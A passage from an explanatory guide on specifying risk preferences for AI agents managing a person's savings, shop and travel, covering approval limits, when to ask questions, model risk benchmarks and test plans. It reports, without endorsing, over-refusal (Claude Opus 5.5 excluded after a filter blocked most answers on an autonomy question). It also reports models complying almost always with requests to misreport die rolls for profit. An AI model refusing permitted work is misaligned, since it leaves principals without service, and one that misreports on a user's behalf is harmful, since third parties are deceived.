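> **Priority:** Limits come before the mandate, and the mandate comes before the trade-offs. If two instructions conflict, follow the one with priority and tell me.

Before using this, Ana should check that the limits allow what the other parts require. If stocks fall by 30%, the agent has to buy about $7,300 of stocks to bring them back to 41% of the portfolio, which is under the $10,000 cap. With a $5,000 cap, it would need her approval to do this in a single trade during a crash, when she is most likely to say no. The shop's best order of 180 items costs $720, which is also within the limits. Only the first purchase of stocks, about $41,000, needs her approval. Under the stated assumptions, and if returns follow a bell curve, she would lose more than $10,000 in about one year out of 40.

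The dates for asking her about risk are fixed because an answer given just after a crash partly reflects her mood, as in the model by Capponi and colleagues.

### A shorter version for travel

A travel agent needs fewer instructions because a single trip puts less at stake:

> Spend at most $900 a trip, on a card with that limit. Treat a missed connection as being as bad as 40 hours of waiting. Never book the last flight of the day if I have to be somewhere that evening. If my calendar doesn't show what the trip is for, ask before you search. Ask before you buy a nonrefundable ticket for more than $300. If I don't reply, hold a fare that I can cancel.

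The agent can use the 40 hours in place of a utility function. Given a choice between a one-hour and a four-hour connection, it should take the one-hour connection only if the chance of missing it is below 7.7%. In the earlier example the chance was 10%, so the agent would book the four-hour connection.

Approval rules like these match what many people say they want. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks an AI agent might do for them. People were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health tasks. When answering in their own words, many said they wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision.

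### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory has a standard rule for when to ask, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied to language models:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent should ask only if this value exceeds what the question costs the user in time and effort.

Suppose the agent knows only that Ana's γ is either 2 or 6, with equal probability. By the formula used earlier, a share in stocks that is a distance d from the best one costs her (γ/2) × 0.18² × d² of her wealth each year, where γ is her true value. On $100,000, that gives:

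| γ the agent uses | Share in stocks | Yearly cost if γ is really 2 | Yearly cost if γ is really 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | $0 | $1,646 | $823 |
| 4 | 31% | $309 | $103 | $206 |
| 6 | 21% | $549 | $0 | $274 |

Treating a cautious person as bold costs three times as much as the opposite mistake. Using a γ of 4 gives the lowest average cost, $206 a year. An answer that established her γ with certainty would save that amount, so no answer about her γ can be worth more than $206 a year.

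Real answers are worth less because they are noisy. If Ana's answer points to the right value 80% of the time, the agent still has to hedge, so it should hold 44% in stocks after an answer that points to 2 and 24% after one that points to 6. The answer saves her only $61 a year on average, which still justifies a five-minute question but not an hour of questionnaires every month.

The agent can't find this loss by checking its own calculations. *Second Order Risk* (2009) points out that a portfolio chosen with a slightly wrong model is optimal by that model's calculations, so the forecast leaves out the loss. An agent that wrongly uses a γ of 2 will calculate that 62% in stocks is ideal. It needs a range of plausible γ values to see that asking the principal a question might help.

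Sometimes asking about risk tolerance doesn't help, because the answer wouldn't change the decision. If the supplier has a 5% chance of failing, Ana should pay in advance whether her γ is 2 or 6, since 5% is below both thresholds (about 17% and 11%). The agent would do better to look at the supplier's accounts.

For the flight, asking Ana is clearly worthwhile. Suppose a missed connection would be as bad as 15 hours of waiting if she has no plans that evening and as bad as 50 if she has a job interview, and the agent considers both equally likely. The short connection is then equivalent to 2.4 or 5.9 hours of waiting, or 4.15 on average, so without asking, the agent should book the four-hour one. If it asks, it can book the short connection when she has no plans and the four-hour one when she has an interview, which lowers the average to 3.2 hours. Asking saves her the equivalent of 48 minutes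 of waiting on average, and she can answer in a few seconds.

### A cap on questions

In practice, the agent has to estimate all these probabilities itself. Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

A later test was less favorable to the value-of-information rule. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated users. They measured how much of the user's attention the questions took, adding a penalty for questions that were hard to read or unnecessary. An adapted version of the rule took about as much attention as letting the agents ask freely, and agents using it did slightly worse at their tasks.

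A simple cap saved more attention. Limiting agents to one to three questions cut the demands on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. When the agents also checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, those demands fell by another 13%. Ana's specification therefore caps questions and tells the agent to check her records first. It exempts mandatory confirmations, as Zhang and colleagues do, so that the agent doesn't skip an approval after using up its questions.

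The timing of a question can matter as much as its content. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at different points while the agent worked. In one set of tasks, when the missing information was the goal, the success rate (at least one success in three attempts) was 78% if the agent learned the goal after 10% of the work, 50% if it learned it after 30%, and 40% if it never did. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, could wait until about halfway.

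Unprompted, the models asked about goals too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may have better timing, but a developer can avoid the problem by having the travel agent ask about the purpose of the trip before it searches.

### What the agent does when told nothing

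A developer should first test the agent without any instructions about risk. If the agent is cautious by default and the developer tests it only with Ana's specification, they can't tell whether the specification had any effect.

Mikaelson and colleagues built the broadest test of these defaults for the research organization Rethink Priorities in November 2026. In the basic version, a model chooses between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. It makes each of the 11 choices 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to the answers to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would pick each option half the time. A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, so a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

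Most newer models come close to that. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. The situation also affects newer models' choices less. The full set of tests has 21 situations, including choices about crops, medicine and a pension fund. In older versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the situation moved the choice away from what the numbers alone would predict in 5 to 13 of the 21. In their successors, it did so in at most one, the pension fund.

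Older models could usually calculate the averages too, but the situation more often led them to choose the option with the lower average. Among replies in which GPT models chose the higher average, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. A model that makes the same calculation every time is predictable, but it may ignore a good reason for caution, such as a law or a patient's health.

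The pension fund is the case most like Ana's. The model chooses there between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious in this case, though they were nearly neutral elsewhere. A developer who tested them only with tokens would have misjudged how they handle savings.

Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than the other leading models and more sensitive to the situation. It was strongly cautious in six of the 13 realistic scenarios. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it would receive the tokens itself, 7.98 when a human would and 9.48 when another AI would. In one answer about the pension fund, it argued that a bad decade would hurt retired teachers more than a good one would help them. Ana might agree with that reasoning, but it came from the model, not her instructions.

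Opus 5's answers were also the least stable. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.312 tokens, compared with 0.034 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 "more stable" at one point, which contradicts these figures.) Swapping the order of the two options changed its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed it by 1.46. Neither change affected the other three models.

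Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On a question about how much autonomy an AI should have, a safety filter blocked 89% of its answers when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. An agent that refuses such questions would leave Ana's money where it is.

The benchmark used only gambles with even odds and imaginary payoffs, so it can't show how a model would treat a 4% chance of losing $60,000. Ana's developer should add a few choices like that.

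### How far a default carries over

Facts about the principal that don't mention risk can still change the default. Cho and colleagues also had their three models answer Schwab's questionnaire simply as an individual investor, 100 times each. GPT-4o's risk score averaged 24.7, which is "moderately aggressive", while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 20.0 and Llama 3.1 averaged 19.7, both "moderate". GPT-4o's average rose to 29.9 for an investor in their twenties and fell to 19.9 for one in their fifties. It was 13.2 for an investor with below-average wealth and 29.6 for one with above-average wealth. A developer should therefore test the default with and without Ana's personal details.

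A default may also not carry over to a different task. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on steering a drone in the wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. The participants rated the danger before each decision, which made it possible to separate their beliefs about the risk from their willingness to take it.

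Five of the six models kept nearly the same rank from cautious to bold in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the agreement between the drone ranking and the other two could be due to chance. Even a model that keeps its rank can become bolder in a new task if the others do too. These results fit Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that context can change how cautious a model is.

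Training can also build in caution that instructions don't remove. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models and then trained five to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% improvement on ethics questions went with a 2% to 8% drop in willingness to take risks. They also told a small model, Mistral 7B, which attitude to adopt, and asked it how much to put in stocks on a scale from 0 to 10:

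| Instruction | Original model | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Seek risk | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| Be neutral | 4.32 | 3.43 |
| Avoid risk | 3.56 | 3.61 |

After the training, the model invested similar amounts whatever the instruction, and slightly more when told to avoid risk than when told to be neutral. A risk-tolerant principal could not have used these instructions to make the model match their preference. The training also made the model's language much more negative, so some of the caution may have been general pessimism. GPT-5.6's near-neutral scores suggest that safety training doesn't always make a model cautious.

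### Five tests for the instructed agent

Once the developer knows the default, they can add Ana's specification and test the whole agent, including the optimizer and the limits. The thresholds below are judgment calls for an agent managing her savings, and a developer should tighten them if more is at stake.

| Test | What to do | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | Compare the agent with Ana on 40 choices that nobody used to set it up | It matches her within 10 points of how often she repeats her own choices, with no expensive mistakes | It does no better than a rule of taking the higher average |
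| Order across levels | Change γ to 2, 3 and 5 and leave everything else the same | The share in stocks falls each time and is within five points of 62%, 41% and 25% | The share barely moves, jumps to an extreme or rises |
| Repeated answers | Ask each question 50 times, with the wording and the order of options changed | Shares in stocks have a standard deviation below five points, and yes-or-no decisions with large stakes never change | Swapping two options reverses the decision |
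| New cases | Try larger sums, another domain, an unlisted offer, a market shock, an unexpected bill and an auction | It does what Ana would do, or asks her | It accepts an unlisted offer without asking |
| Long run | Simulate a year with a crash, a false message and an unexpected bill | It breaks no limit, returns to its target and asks no more than three optional questions a month | Its trades grow, or it forgets instructions that it followed in January |

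The match rate is imprecise for a single person. If the agent's true rate is 75%, a test with 40 choices will usually show a rate between 61% and 89%. The match rate is also a poor measure of how much the agent's mistakes cost. If the agent accepts a possible loss of $13,000 for an even chance of gaining $20,000, just above Ana's own maximum, the mistake costs her the equivalent of about $390. If it accepts a possible loss of $18,000, the cost is about $4,250. The developer should therefore add up the costs as well as count the matches.

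The five-point tolerance for repeated answers is fairly generous, because holding five points too much or too little in stocks costs Ana only about $12 a year. Paying a supplier $16,000 in advance is a yes-or-no decision, and she can't average out a wrong one.

Long runs can reveal errors that are too rare to appear in short tests. If an agent misapplies the specification in one of every 200 decisions, a test of 50 decisions will probably contain no errors, but a test of 200 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Even after 50 runs without a broken limit, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%, and it takes about 300 such runs to lower that upper bound to 1%. No practical test can rule out a rare disaster, so the agent still needs limits in the broker's software after it has passed.

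The developer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes. An update that moves the model's default risk attitude from cautious to neutral could change how the agent applies every part of the specification that it has to interpret.

### How the settings screen changes the request

These tests take Ana's instructions as given, but the way she enters them can affect what she asks for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to do it. The share who were honest, or asked the machine to be, depended heavily on the interface:

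| Interface | Honest |
|---|---|
| No machine | about 95% |
| A rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A choice of training examples | about 50% |
| A dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about 75% asked for honest reports, about the same share as with explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial and the examples let people get a dishonest result without having to ask for it. The real difference may be somewhat smaller than the 15% implies, because any setting other than full accuracy counted as cheating. Some people may have picked a middle setting without seeing it as a lie. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

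When people asked for full cheating in ordinary language, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. About half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty. All four models are now outdated, and current ones may refuse more often.

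The experiment tested honesty, so it doesn't show that a dial makes people ask for more financial risk. But some of the risks an agent takes fall on other people. If Ana's shop agent had a slider from "safe" to "profitable", she could push it toward profit without considering that the agent might mislead a supplier to increase it. Her specification therefore explicitly bans false statements.

A slider for her savings could show the consequences of each setting before she confirms it. At a γ of 2, for example, it would show 62% in stocks and a loss of about $18,500 if stocks fall by 30%.
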